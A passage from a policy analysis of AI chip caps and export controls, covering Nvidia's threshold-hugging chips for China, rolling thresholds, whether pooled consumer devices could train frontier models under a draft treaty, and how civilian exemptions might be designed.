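|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Links of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | All arithmetic speed, two thirds of link speed |
| H800 | Links of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | All 16-bit speed, 44% of link speed |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | 15% of arithmetic speed, 120% of memory bandwidth |
| RTX 4090 D | TPP of 4,800 | 4,708 | 89% of AI speed, about 95% of gaming speed |
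| RTX 5090 D | TPP of 4,800 | 4,750 | 71% of AI speed, nearly all gaming speed |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s | 1,344 GB/s | 71% of AI speed, 75% of memory and bandwidth |

The TPP figures are calculated from Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia designed each of the three chips that had to meet a TPP limit to come within 2 per cent of it. The RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card for China, reportedly came even closer to the bandwidth limit, at 1,398 gigabytes a second.

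The gaming cards offer the most encouraging evidence for a product cap. Nvidia cut the RTX 5090 D's AI speed by almost a third with little effect on gamers. If regulators set a cap's TPP limit at 4,800, the same change could keep the best gaming cards on sale everywhere. But the card kept its full memory bandwidth, so it was still good at running finished AI models. Limiting bandwidth as well left gamers with less memory.

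### The cryptocurrency limiter

Nvidia had already tried to make a gaming card unattractive to cryptocurrency miners. In February 2021, during the second mining boom, it released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the card's mining speed without slowing games. The separate cards Nvidia introduced for miners at about the same time brought in $550 million in its 2022 financial year.

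The limiter failed in less than three weeks. By mid-March, people were mining at full speed on some RTX 3060s. Nvidia added a stronger version to new cards from May, but miners recovered part of the lost speed within a few months and all of it within a year.

Nvidia's limits on arithmetic speed have lasted longer than its mining limiter. IAPS notes that the company has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer cards. For several generations, its gaming cards have done the kind of 16-bit arithmetic most used in training at half the speed of workstation cards with the same processor, and that restriction appears to have held. It applies to every program, whereas the mining limiter had to detect a particular use, and miners had a strong financial reason to defeat it.

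### January 2026: a limit set around existing chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule followed five weeks later and set a TPP limit of 21,000. The H200 scores 15,840, nearly seven times as much as the H20, so Nvidia did not have to weaken it.

The rule gives designers little reason to create a new chip just below the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, and exporters must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. The rule also requires laboratory tests, which makes it stricter than the 2022 rule, which took a chip's speed from the highest figure in its maker's manual or brochure.

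The rule also caps shipments of a product to China at half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The Institute for Progress estimated that this could allow up to about a million chips, nearly all of them H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered twice that many.

### A threshold that moves

Five months earlier, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had proposed a different approach, a "rolling technical threshold", in a letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). American companies could sell chips to China only if the chips were no more than marginally better than the best that China could make itself in commercial quantities. US intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year, and regulators would set limits on TPP, performance density,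 link speed and memory bandwidth.

A limit that rises as China's chips improve would solve two problems with a fixed threshold. A fixed limit eventually blocks American chips that are no better than Chinese ones, so it costs American companies sales without slowing Chinese AI. The moving limit would also be harder to design around, because regulators would compare chips on four measures at once. Huawei's leading chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had about five times the H20's arithmetic speed, but the H20 had about 25 per cent more memory bandwidth, which a regulator using all four measures would have noticed.

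The letter doesn't define "marginal improvement", so some cases are hard to judge. The H200, for example, is about 30 per cent faster at arithmetic than the Ascend 910C and has 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. A yearly review could also be too slow, since Nvidia often had a new design ready within four months. And China might hide or exaggerate its progress if American sales depended on it.

Moolenaar combined the threshold with a limit on quantity, to prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". Under that limit, China's total AI computing power, including chips it made itself, could not exceed 10 per cent of America's. According to the letter, American companies bought around 14 million AI chips in 2025, and Huawei made no more than 200,000. If all chips counted equally, a 10 per cent limit on that year's additions would have allowed China 1.4 million chips, of which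 at least 1.2 million could have been imported. That is more than the Institute for Progress's estimate for the January 2026 rule, so a total limit would not necessarily have been stricter.

Unlike a threshold for each chip, a total limit addresses the problem of buyers combining weaker chips. Ansari points out that export controls depend on preventing restricted buyers from doing this, but have no way to do so. The US government took a step towards a total limit in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use controlled chips to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 760 H100s. But the rule covers only chips on the control list, so it would apparently not cover a data centre that used only chips with the H20's scores.

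A worldwide cap would have no outside rival to base a moving threshold on. Regulators could base it on the best gaming laptops instead, but exempt chips would keep improving, so the cap would also need to limit how many of them AI companies could use.

### What would carry over to a production cap?

Designers would have a stronger incentive to get around a production cap than they have had to get around export controls. Before the October 2023 export rule, China and the other affected countries provided about 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia redesigned several chips to protect that revenue, while selling its best chips freely to everyone else. Under a cap, designers could sell an exempt AI chip to buyers worldwide whose demand the cap had left unmet.

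A cap would also let regulators act earlier. Export rules mostly apply when a company ships a finished chip, whereas a cap could require approval before a factory starts making it. Any new design could count against the quota until regulators exempted it, so a designer would gain nothing by releasing one before they had reviewed it. A company that misjudged the rules would find out before it built up a large inventory like Nvidia's stock of H20s. But makers of phones and PCs would need fast approvals, because they release new processors every year.

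All six of Nvidia's chips for China in the table use processor dies that it was already making for other products, so inspecting die designs would not have been enough to detect them. The A800's die is the A100's with some links disabled, and the H20's is the H100's with many circuits switched off. Regulators could deal with this by scoring each die as if everything on it worked. But designers also switch off circuits so that they can sell partly faulty dies in cheaper products. Scoring dies this way could bring some of those products under the quota and waste silicon that gamers now use.

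American regulators have already tried to make foundries check chips before shipping them, with mixed results. In 2023 they told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. By January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some controlled chips had fewer transistors than that. It also warned that a customer could order dies just below the limit and have another company package them into a controlled product. The foundry might not be able to tell, because contracts can prevent it from studying a customer's design files, and a chip's speed is hard to judge from those files anyway. A law establishing a cap could override the contracts, but inspectors would still need to know how to interpret the designs.

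False information about the customer is a separate problem. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC had reportedly made the die for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. A cap that applied to every customer would make such deception less useful, because TSMC would count the die toward the cap no matter who ordered it.

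The H20 also shows how a poorly chosen threshold could harm buyers of ordinary chips. It uses as much processor silicon as an H100 and a fifth more HBM. Suppose a product cap freed 48,000 wafers a month, as in the earlier example, but exempted chips like the H20. If AI companies bought enough exempt chips to use all those wafers, they would recover only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed they had lost, and phone and PC makers would get no extra wafers. Many AI companies might want such chips, because they run finished models as well as an H100 does. A limit on performance density would make this worse, because it would give designers a reason to spread the same computing power over more silicon. Counting every chip with HBM towards the cap would cover the H20, though designers could then try to build similar chips with other memory.

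## Could exempt devices be combined to train a frontier model?

Phones and laptops almost certainly couldn't be combined to train a frontier model in secret with today's training methods. A warehouse of gaming cards couldn't match the largest AI data centres, but it could do enough training to break an agreement as strict as the MIRI draft. An exempt supercomputer would be more dangerous than either, because it already has the memory and fast links that training needs. These answers depend on how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model, and that amount is falling.

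### Why many small chips add up badly

A collection of small devices would achieve a much smaller share of its rated speed than a data centre does, partly because each device has so little memory. If training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, a phone with 8 gigabytes could train a model with at most half a billion parameters, with nothing else running. A trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 2,000 phones, and each phone would repeatedly have to wait for results from the others.

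Home internet connections are also far too slow for the usual way of training. Suppose the owner of an RTX 5090 trains a copy of a 2-billion-parameter model at home and sends the changes to other participants after each step. At 2 bytes per parameter, the changes come to 4 gigabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to upload at 20 megabits a second. An H100's links could move them in a few thousandths of a second.

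More devices also mean more waiting. If 10,000 devices each have a 99.9 per cent chance of finishing a step on time, they all finish on time about once in 22,000 steps. The organiser can ignore late devices, but that wastes their work.

Newer methods partly avoid this problem by letting each device train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes. If a step takes 10 seconds and the RTX 5090 shares its changes every 500 steps, it computes for 83 minutes and then uploads for 27 minutes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that such methods could make training possible at ordinary internet speeds. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and the method works best when each participant has enough memory to hold the whole model.

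Ansari notes that start-ups have used these methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents. In July 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Even that run used AI chips in different places, not consumer devices.

The largest known training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. 0.1 per cent of that is 5 × 10²³, which is half of the 10²⁴ operations at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run.

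Distance alone is not the main obstacle to combining devices. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, so the plan links giant data centres and gives little evidence about whether phones could be linked.

### Phones and PCs in private hands

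Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander reports the figure without the calculation behind it, but a rough check is possible.

Suppose the world has 5 billion smartphones averaging 0.005 H100-equivalents each and 1.5 billion PCs averaging 0.02, including their graphics cards. These averages are guesses. Together the devices would match the rated speed of 55 million H100s, and 5 to 10 per cent of them would match about 3 to 5 million. To complete 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, that share would have to achieve 1 to 2 per cent of its rated speed. That seems possible, so Plan A's estimate is reasonable for a run of that size. A run ten times as large would require 10 to 20 per cent, which looks very optimistic for phones on home connections.

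On these assumptions, the organiser would need 325 to 650 million devices. Alexander can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, and argues that it couldn't do so secretly. Malware would also be hard to hide, because a phone at full load uses roughly 10 watts, which would drain a 15-watt-hour battery in an hour and a half.

Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and was the first such project to pass a billion billion operations a second, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. At that speed, 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 16 years. Today's cards are much faster at AI arithmetic, but Folding@home's task was easier to distribute, because the computers could work on separate pieces of a simulation without constantly exchanging data.

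### The limit of 16 H100-equivalents

The MIRI draft would allow groups of chips to go unmonitored up to a limit of 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Any larger group would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit.

The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Scher and colleagues chose that speed because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The last condition applies at any speed, so training over a slow connection would still be illegal if the combined chips exceeded the limit, though it would be harder to notice.

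Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 because of how long illegal training would take. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where training is banned. That many chips would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own them. Scher and colleagues expect even this limit to be hard to enforce, but say it might have to fall to eight.

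Someone could still spread a training run over many permitted clusters. If slow links between them didn't reduce their speed, 24 clusters of 16 H100s, with about $12 million worth of chips, could reach 10²⁴ operations in a month. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* identifies distributed training as a loophole in an earlier version of the limit, which counted only computing speed. The memory limit makes distributed training harder, because at 16 bytes per parameter, the 1,280 gigabytes allowed in one cluster is enough to train a model of at most 80 billion parameters.

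The memory limit matters even more for slow chips with a lot of memory, such as AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 laptop chip with 128 gigabytes. If only speed counted, 171 laptops with this chip could share a building without monitoring. Together they would have 22 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model of more than a trillion parameters during training, although they would train it extremely slowly.

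An eleventh laptop would put the group over the memory limit. An ordinary engineering office might then need inspectors, although its eleven laptops would have about as much computing power as one H100. This would depend on whether regulators counted memory shared by a laptop's processor and graphics cores, and the draft doesn't specify that.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that a memory limit might be enough to deal with distributed training. If it weren't, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, but this would require more intrusive tracking. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent operator might disguise it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* lists whistleblowers and forensic accounting as other possible remedies.

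### A warehouse of gaming cards

The MIRI limit would allow at most 37 RTX 5090s to be combined. At October 2026 prices, they would cost about $315,000, and they would use 21 kilowatts. In the higher-precision mode usually used for training, together they are only as fast as eight H100s. At 35 per cent of that speed, they would take nearly 12 years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

The table shows how many cards it would take to match larger clusters in that mode. These counts don't account for the cards' slower links, so the real numbers would be higher. Colossus 2's computing power is a rough estimate, and the electricity figures leave out cooling and the rest of each computer.

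| Cluster to match | RTX 5090s | Cost at $8,500 each | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 4,700 | $40 million | 2.7 MW |
| 10,000 H100s | 47,000 | $400 million | 27 MW |
| 100,000 H100s | 471,000 | $4 billion | 271 MW |
| Colossus 2 (about 1.3 million H100-equivalents) | 6.2 million | $53 billion | 3.6 GW |

A buyer couldn't plausibly collect 6 million of these cards in secret, because purchases on that scale would raise prices. Cryptocurrency miners helped to push up prices in early 2021 by buying an estimated 700,000 in a quarter. Inspectors would also easily find a warehouse that used several gigawatts.

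Smaller warehouses are harder to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their large cooling equipment. A 1-megawatt site has chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. But the evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is limited to one image-recognition project, which found every larger site in its sample and missed the four smaller ones.

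Gaming cards use much more electricity than H100s for the same work, so a warehouse of them is easier to find. About 17,400 RTX 5090s would use 10 megawatts and have the rated speed of 3,700 H100s. If slow links held them to 10 per cent of that speed, they would still reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would take 43 years. A warehouse of this size, just small enough to avoid detection by satellite, could therefore break the MIRI draft's ban but couldn't train a model on the scale of 2025's largest.

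Electricity records might reveal the warehouse, because the cards would run at full power day and night. But cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand, so an operator could claim to be mining cryptocurrency. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 mining sites, some using as much as 500 megawatts.

Purchase records are less useful for gaming cards than for accelerators. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but shops sell gaming cards to millions of private buyers. Under the MIRI draft, governments would make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Two RTX 5090s total only 0.85, so someone could stay below that threshold by buying two at a time, but would need 8,700 purchases to collect 17,400 cards. With so few RTX 5090s on sale in late 2026, sellers would probably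 notice, though a buyer with several years and many helpers might succeed. *How to Catch a GPU* gives a fairly optimistic assessment of controlling new chips, but it covers only AI accelerators, which governments could track from the factory.

### An exempt supercomputer

A government could misuse a single supercomputer instead of combining exempt devices. El Capitan could do enough training to break the MIRI draft's ban in less than a day, and could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about a year. If an agreement had stopped other large training runs, that much computation could be enough to put the government ahead.

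Inspectors already know where such machines are, so they need to find out what the machines are doing. Power readings can't show this, but more detailed measurements might, because high-end graphics processors behave differently when they run different kinds of program. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes work by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that uses these differences to detect hidden training. The method is more promising for civilian machines, because a laboratory that simulates nuclear weapons might refuse to share even these measurements.

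### How fast would a safe exemption shrink?

The strongest objection to exempting consumer devices is that AI researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall just as fast. They conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt governments could monitor all these computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

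The table applies that rate to the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. It counts computing speed only and assumes that the devices themselves don't improve.

| Years after the limit takes effect | Limit in H100-equivalents | RTX 5090s allowed | AMD laptops allowed | iPhones with an A18 Pro allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 37 | 171 | 723 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 12 | 57 | 241 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4 | 19 | 80 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 1 | 6 | 26 |
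| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single RTX 5090 would exceed the limit after about three years and four months, and a single phone after six years. Better hardware would shorten these times. If the top gaming card kept improving by 24 per cent a year, it would exceed the limit after about two years and nine months.

The starting point may be too cautious. A critic in an online discussion of the treaty calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which had not caused a catastrophe. If the danger starts at 5 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁴, the limit could be 500 times higher. But if the limit then fell by a factor of three each year, it would be back to the original starting point in less than six years. A single RTX 5090 would exceed it after nine years and a phone after nearly twelve.

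The table also accounts only for computing speed. An RTX 5090 has enough memory to train a model with only about 2 billion parameters by the usual method, and nobody knows whether a model that small could ever be dangerous. Better algorithms might reduce the memory needed as well as the arithmetic, but the threefold estimate doesn't cover memory. The dates are therefore closer to the earliest that a single device could become dangerous, assuming progress at the average rate, than to a forecast of when one will.

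A sudden discovery could leave too little time to lower the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. After another such discovery, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about two to have the same effect.

### Would restricting research solve the problem?

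MIRI proposes slowing these discoveries. Its draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines monitoring, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could enforce the ban largely through interviews and whistleblowers. If the ban cut the yearly fall in the compute needed from threefold to 1.5-fold, a single RTX 5090 would take nine years to cross the original line instead of a little over three.

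Some critics think algorithms would improve more slowly under an agreement even without such a ban. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* guessed that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If small devices therefore took ten years to gain what they now gain in one, the RTX 5090 would take 33 years to cross the line. The 90 per cent figure is a guess, but how much progress depends on large-scale computing matters, because the threefold estimate describes a period when companies were using more computing every year.

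Sudden breakthroughs may also be less likely than MIRI fears. A commenter in *introduction for and reactions to plan a* argues that designs that work far better with far less computing have been rare, and that Plan A gives little reason to expect more of them. This argument is sensible for a ten-year agreement but less reassuring for one meant to last several decades, since a single breakthrough could make the exemptions unsafe.

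Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to secrecy. The AI Futures Project wants all AI research made public so that other countries can monitor it and enforce the rules, although the plan also tries to slow algorithmic progress. Its defenders worry that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. But publication makes exemptions riskier, because anyone with a few gaming cards could use a more efficient method as soon as it was published.

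Keeping the method secret would not remove the danger either. One commenter on *AI 2040* proposed that American and Chinese officials supervise each other's research, which would mean both governments learned of a breakthrough. Another participant pointed out that each government could then use the breakthrough without the other knowing, and that this would be easier to hide if it needed less computing.

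## How could civilian exemptions be run without opening loopholes?

Governments would probably need several kinds of exemption, because they could not license billions of phone owners but could have a few dozen supercomputing centres account for every chip they hold. The most workable combination leaves ordinary consumer chips outside the cap, sets aside a fixed quantity of accelerators for science, and gives small users time on shared machines. Each exemption would also give AI companies an incentive to pose as its intended users.

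| Design | How it works | Whom it protects | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt a class of chip | Makers sell unlimited numbers of any chip that meets the definition | Buyers of phones, PCs and gaming cards | Design an AI chip that qualifies, or collect exempt chips |
| Reserved quota | Regulators set aside part of the capped output | Laboratories, universities, essential industry | Call AI training science, or resell the chips |
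| Licences by user | Only approved organisations may buy capped chips | Established customers | Buy through a front company, or change the use later |
| Small-order allowance | Anyone may buy up to a fixed amount without a licence | Small companies and research groups | Split a large order among many buyers |
| Time on shared machines | Users rent time on a monitored computer | Researchers with occasional needs | Split or disguise jobs |
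| Priority orders | Makers must fill certain orders first | Hospitals, carmakers, telecoms operators | Exaggerate needs and hoard |

Priority orders let some buyers get chips first under a cap, without increasing the number made. They matter most under a wafer cap or a capacity freeze, when a hospital supplier might otherwise get nothing. Under the US Defense Production Act, the government can oblige a company to fill a rated order before its other orders, and buyers may not use a rating to order more than they need. The EU's Chips Act allows similar orders in a crisis, mainly at factories that accepted the obligation in return for special status or public money. Neither law covers TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but TSMC raised its microcontroller output by about 60 per cent in 2021 after several governments asked for help with the car chip shortage.

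The ranking of buyers matters as much as the order itself. If each of the roughly 90 million cars built each year needed one leading-edge processor the size of a phone's, carmakers would use about 15,000 wafers a month. In the worst case of the earlier wafer-cap example, all buyers outside AI had only 16,000 a month between them. Putting carmakers ahead of phone makers, but not ahead of AI companies, would shift nearly the whole shortage to phones.

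User licences work best when inspectors can visit the buyer afterwards. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, partly by relabelling them under an invented company's name. Licences can also cause disputes between governments. In November 2026, China threatened countermeasures over new American restrictions on exporting and renting AI chips (Ferreira, 2026, *China threatens "countermeasures" on the face of new AI GPU rental*). If both countries ran a worldwide cap, they would have to agree on who licenses the universities in each country.

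Shared machines avoid most of these problems because the chips stay with the operator. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of training runs starting at 10²² operations, which is about 7,000 hours on one H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed. Most university projects would fall below that. Someone would need about 100 accounts to reach 10²⁴ operations, where the draft's ban begins, while keeping each account within 7,000 hours. The jobs on those accounts would have to keep exchanging data inside a computer that the operator controls.

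### How small is a small order?

The US government's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have limited AI chip exports to most countries, included an allowance for small orders. Each buyer in those countries could have received chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These chips would not have counted towards the national limit, which for most countries was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Thirty buyers using their full allowance for one year could therefore have imported more than their country's three-year limit.

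The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply, so there is no evidence of how many buyers would have split their orders. A buyer with the full allowance of 1,700 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would need more than 23 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used in the largest training runs of 2025. Twenty front companies pooling their allowances could do it in 14 months. A single buyer could reach 10²⁴ operations in 17 days, so the allowance would be far too generous for the MIRI draft, in which Scher and colleagues allow only 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring.

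A later draft rule, which the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026, reportedly included a lighter tier of review for up to 1,000 chips. An allowance based on the number of chips permits more computing power with each new generation. A thousand B200s have about as much computing power as 2,300 H100s, and a thousand Rubins have about as much as 4,000.

Regulators could make it harder to split orders between companies by counting orders by building as well as by company. A buyer can easily register twenty companies, but ordinary training methods work best with all the chips in one place, and inspectors can check a delivery address.

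### Plan A's rules for consumer chips

Plan A begins by exempting consumer hardware completely. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that nobody would lose a phone or laptop or need a licence to buy one. According to the plan, nobody could secretly collect enough of today's phones and computers to train a frontier model. But if advanced AI set off an economic boom and factories made several times as many devices, the number needed would be a smaller share of the total and easier to hide.

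If consumer output seemed on track to reach about twice its present level, governments could introduce cap-and-trade, require makers to redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't be used to train AI, or do both. If they did both, only ordinary chips would need permits, and makers could sell redesigned ones without limit. Alexander compares the permits to a tax, since buyers would pay more but wouldn't need permission. He expects any permit period to be brief, holding demand at roughly its 2034 level until redesigned chips were ready. He thinks it more likely that makers would redesign their chips in time to avoid any tax or limit.

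If permits cost $20 per 1,000 TPP, the permit for an A18 Pro phone processor would cost $7, for the AMD laptop chip $30 and for an RTX 5090 $134. The RTX 5090 permit would add less than 2 per cent to the card's October 2026 price, so it would hardly deter an AI company. Permits would therefore limit how many chips exist without ensuring that gamers get them.

Permit trading favours whoever has the most money. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues that the cost of computing has already marginalised academics and smaller companies, and proposes a trading scheme that would reward efficiency. A scheme for consumer chips would need to protect cheap devices, for example by giving free permits to any chip below a low threshold of total processing performance (TPP).

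It is also unclear how "twice today's level" would be measured. Alexander expects consumer output to double by the mid-2030s at current rates, which implies growth of about 8 per cent a year. The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card has grown by about 24 per cent a year, and at that rate the same number of cards would provide twice the computing power in little more than three years. Device output may not double for decades, because phone shipments are falling. Output could therefore reach the trigger around 2030 or never, depending on the unit. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects more generally that Plan A lacks decision procedures. The trigger for consumer chips illustrates this problem, because the two governments would have to agree on both a measurement and a forecast.

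Some readers of the plan objected for more personal reasons. One had built a home computer from old server parts and feared having to register the next one. A class exemption for consumer chips would not help that person, because it would not cover second-hand accelerators. Others disliked having a computer restrict what its owner can do with it, and one said they would rather go back to hardware from 10 or 20 years ago. Defenders replied that these rules would apply only if consumer computing grew enormously. That makes the rules less likely to take effect, though they would burden the people affected just as much.

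### Could a chip be good for games but useless for training?

Nobody has shown that a chip can be made to run games well but AI poorly. Several critics of Plan A pointed out that games and AI both depend on huge numbers of multiplications and additions. A processor can't detect what those calculations are for. Removing the matrix circuits would not be enough, because the RTX 5090's ordinary graphics circuits can do about 105 trillion operations a second, half the card's usual speed in training. Gamers would also lose features that use the matrix circuits, such as AI software that sharpens the picture.

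Defenders of Plan A argue that a chip only needs to be so slow at training that nobody would bother using it for that. This standard is reasonable today, but the plan would start redesigning chips only after ordinary devices had become numerous or powerful enough to matter for training. By then, a chip that was slow compared with an accelerator might still be fast enough.

Another exchange was about whether an arbitrary limit could work. One commenter noted that American food rules tolerate an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four, and that enforcing this doesn't require a police state. Another replied that no manufacturer earns more by adding hairs, whereas a chip designer profits from getting as close to the limit as possible. Nvidia's redesigns for China support the second argument.

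Slower links between cards look like the most promising change. Cutting an RTX 5090's connection to the rest of the computer to a quarter of its normal speed makes games run only a few per cent slower. Training a large model across many such cards would slow down much more. The restriction would have to be built into the chip, because owners could undo a software setting. It would not stop someone from training a small model or running a finished one on a single card.

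Games consoles restrict software instead of speed. In 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer from 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles, which were cheap and could run Linux. Sony withdrew the Linux option that year, and hackers broke the console's protections about nine months later. A government or large company could presumably break a modern console's protections too if it had no better source of chips, though a locked console is still much less convenient than a gaming card.

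### The case for leaving gaming cards alone

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for exempting gaming cards. It proposes fitting AI chips with a secure second processor that could prove what they had been doing or stop them from breaking agreed rules. Consumer cards would not normally have this processor. The paper suggests that governments could probably exempt these cards altogether if they made some effort to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters and prevent stockpiling.

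The reasons for exempting consumer graphics cards are mostly practical. Data-centre inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice a state or large company using them on a large scale, and the more of the supply it bought, the more obvious this would be. Criminals could still get a few cards, but governments couldn't realistically recall the ones people already own. Restricting new cards would therefore do little to stop criminals and would burden everyone else.

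If more checks proved necessary, officials could ask distributors to show that a random sample of their cards had gone to ordinary consumers. If officials checked one card in a thousand, and forged paperwork fooled them nine times out of ten, they would have an 82 per cent chance of catching someone who bought 17,400 RTX 5090s, the number in the warehouse described earlier, and a 0.4 per cent chance of catching someone who bought 37. Random checks suit this exemption because they would affect very few gamers and be most likely to catch the largest buyers.

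Aarne and Petrie also suggest a small tax on general-purpose consumer chips, or on features such as fast networking. Most buyers could then choose cheaper, console-like chips that are harder to misuse, while people who needed a flexible computer could pay extra. A tax is gentler than Plan A's compulsory redesign, but it would have to be large to affect an AI company's choice.

The argument relies heavily on keeping the weights (the learned parameters) of powerful models secret. Aarne and Petrie expect criminals with a few gaming cards to pose little threat because the secure chips would keep them from obtaining those weights. But developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Without a rule like this, exempt cards could run whatever models companies had released, even if nobody could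 train a frontier model on them.

The case also depends on what an agreement is meant to prevent. MIRI wants to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous level of capability, so the exemption it considers safe shrinks as algorithms improve. Aarne and Petrie want to govern the most powerful systems at any given time. They argue that better algorithms also help the largest developers, who can then use their stronger AI to defend against weaker systems. On that view, a gaming card in 2035 that could train today's best model might be tolerable, because much stronger models would exist by then. That defence would not be available under a halt, because there would be no stronger models.

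### How exemptions shrank under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has long combined production bans with exemptions. Developed countries stopped most production of CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, at the start of 1996. They did the same for methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, in 2005. Governments could request exemptions for uses that needed more time. A technical panel reviewed the requests, and the member countries approved a tonnage for each year.

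Under the CFC phase-out, a use counted as essential only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main essential use. The United States ended sales of the most common CFC inhaler after 2008 and of the last ones after 2013. The replacements were under patent, and the average amount privately insured patients paid rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the 2008 ban. An alternative can therefore be technically adequate but too expensive for some of the people who need it.

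The test for methyl bromide was looser, since farmers could qualify for a critical-use exemption if losing the gas would cause "significant market disruption". In 2005 the United States received an exemption for 9,553 tonnes, 37 per cent of what it had used in 1991. The exemption fell to 3,233 tonnes in 2010 and 235 in 2016, its last year, when it covered only strawberry growers and cured ham producers. From 2005 to 2016 it fell by an average of 29 per cent a year. Yearly review evidently worked, although the exemption started large and took more than a decade to end.

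Exemptions without a limit did much less to reduce use. Countries could use unlimited methyl bromide to treat goods for quarantine or before shipping, and world use for this purpose stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year while critical uses almost vanished. The United States also classed some fumigation of nursery soil as quarantine treatment, which other countries did not. American companies held roughly 10,000 tonnes of old stock around the time of the phase-out, about as much as the first year's exemption, and environmental groups argued that farmers should use this stock first.

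The CFC phase-out also exempted trade in recycled CFCs. In the mid-1990s smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled, and estimates of the illegal trade ran as high as 20,000 tonnes a year. If a cap exempted used chips, dealers might similarly sell new accelerators as second-hand, but serial numbers, which a gas can't carry, could help inspectors tell new chips from used ones.

Consumer chips would have an unlimited exemption, like the quarantine exemption for methyl bromide, which is a reason to publish how many are made and who buys them. A reserve for science would be closer to the critical-use exemption. But farmers found substitutes for methyl bromide, whereas scientists are becoming more dependent on AI chips, so laboratories might need their reserve for as long as the cap lasted.

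### A worked allocation for science

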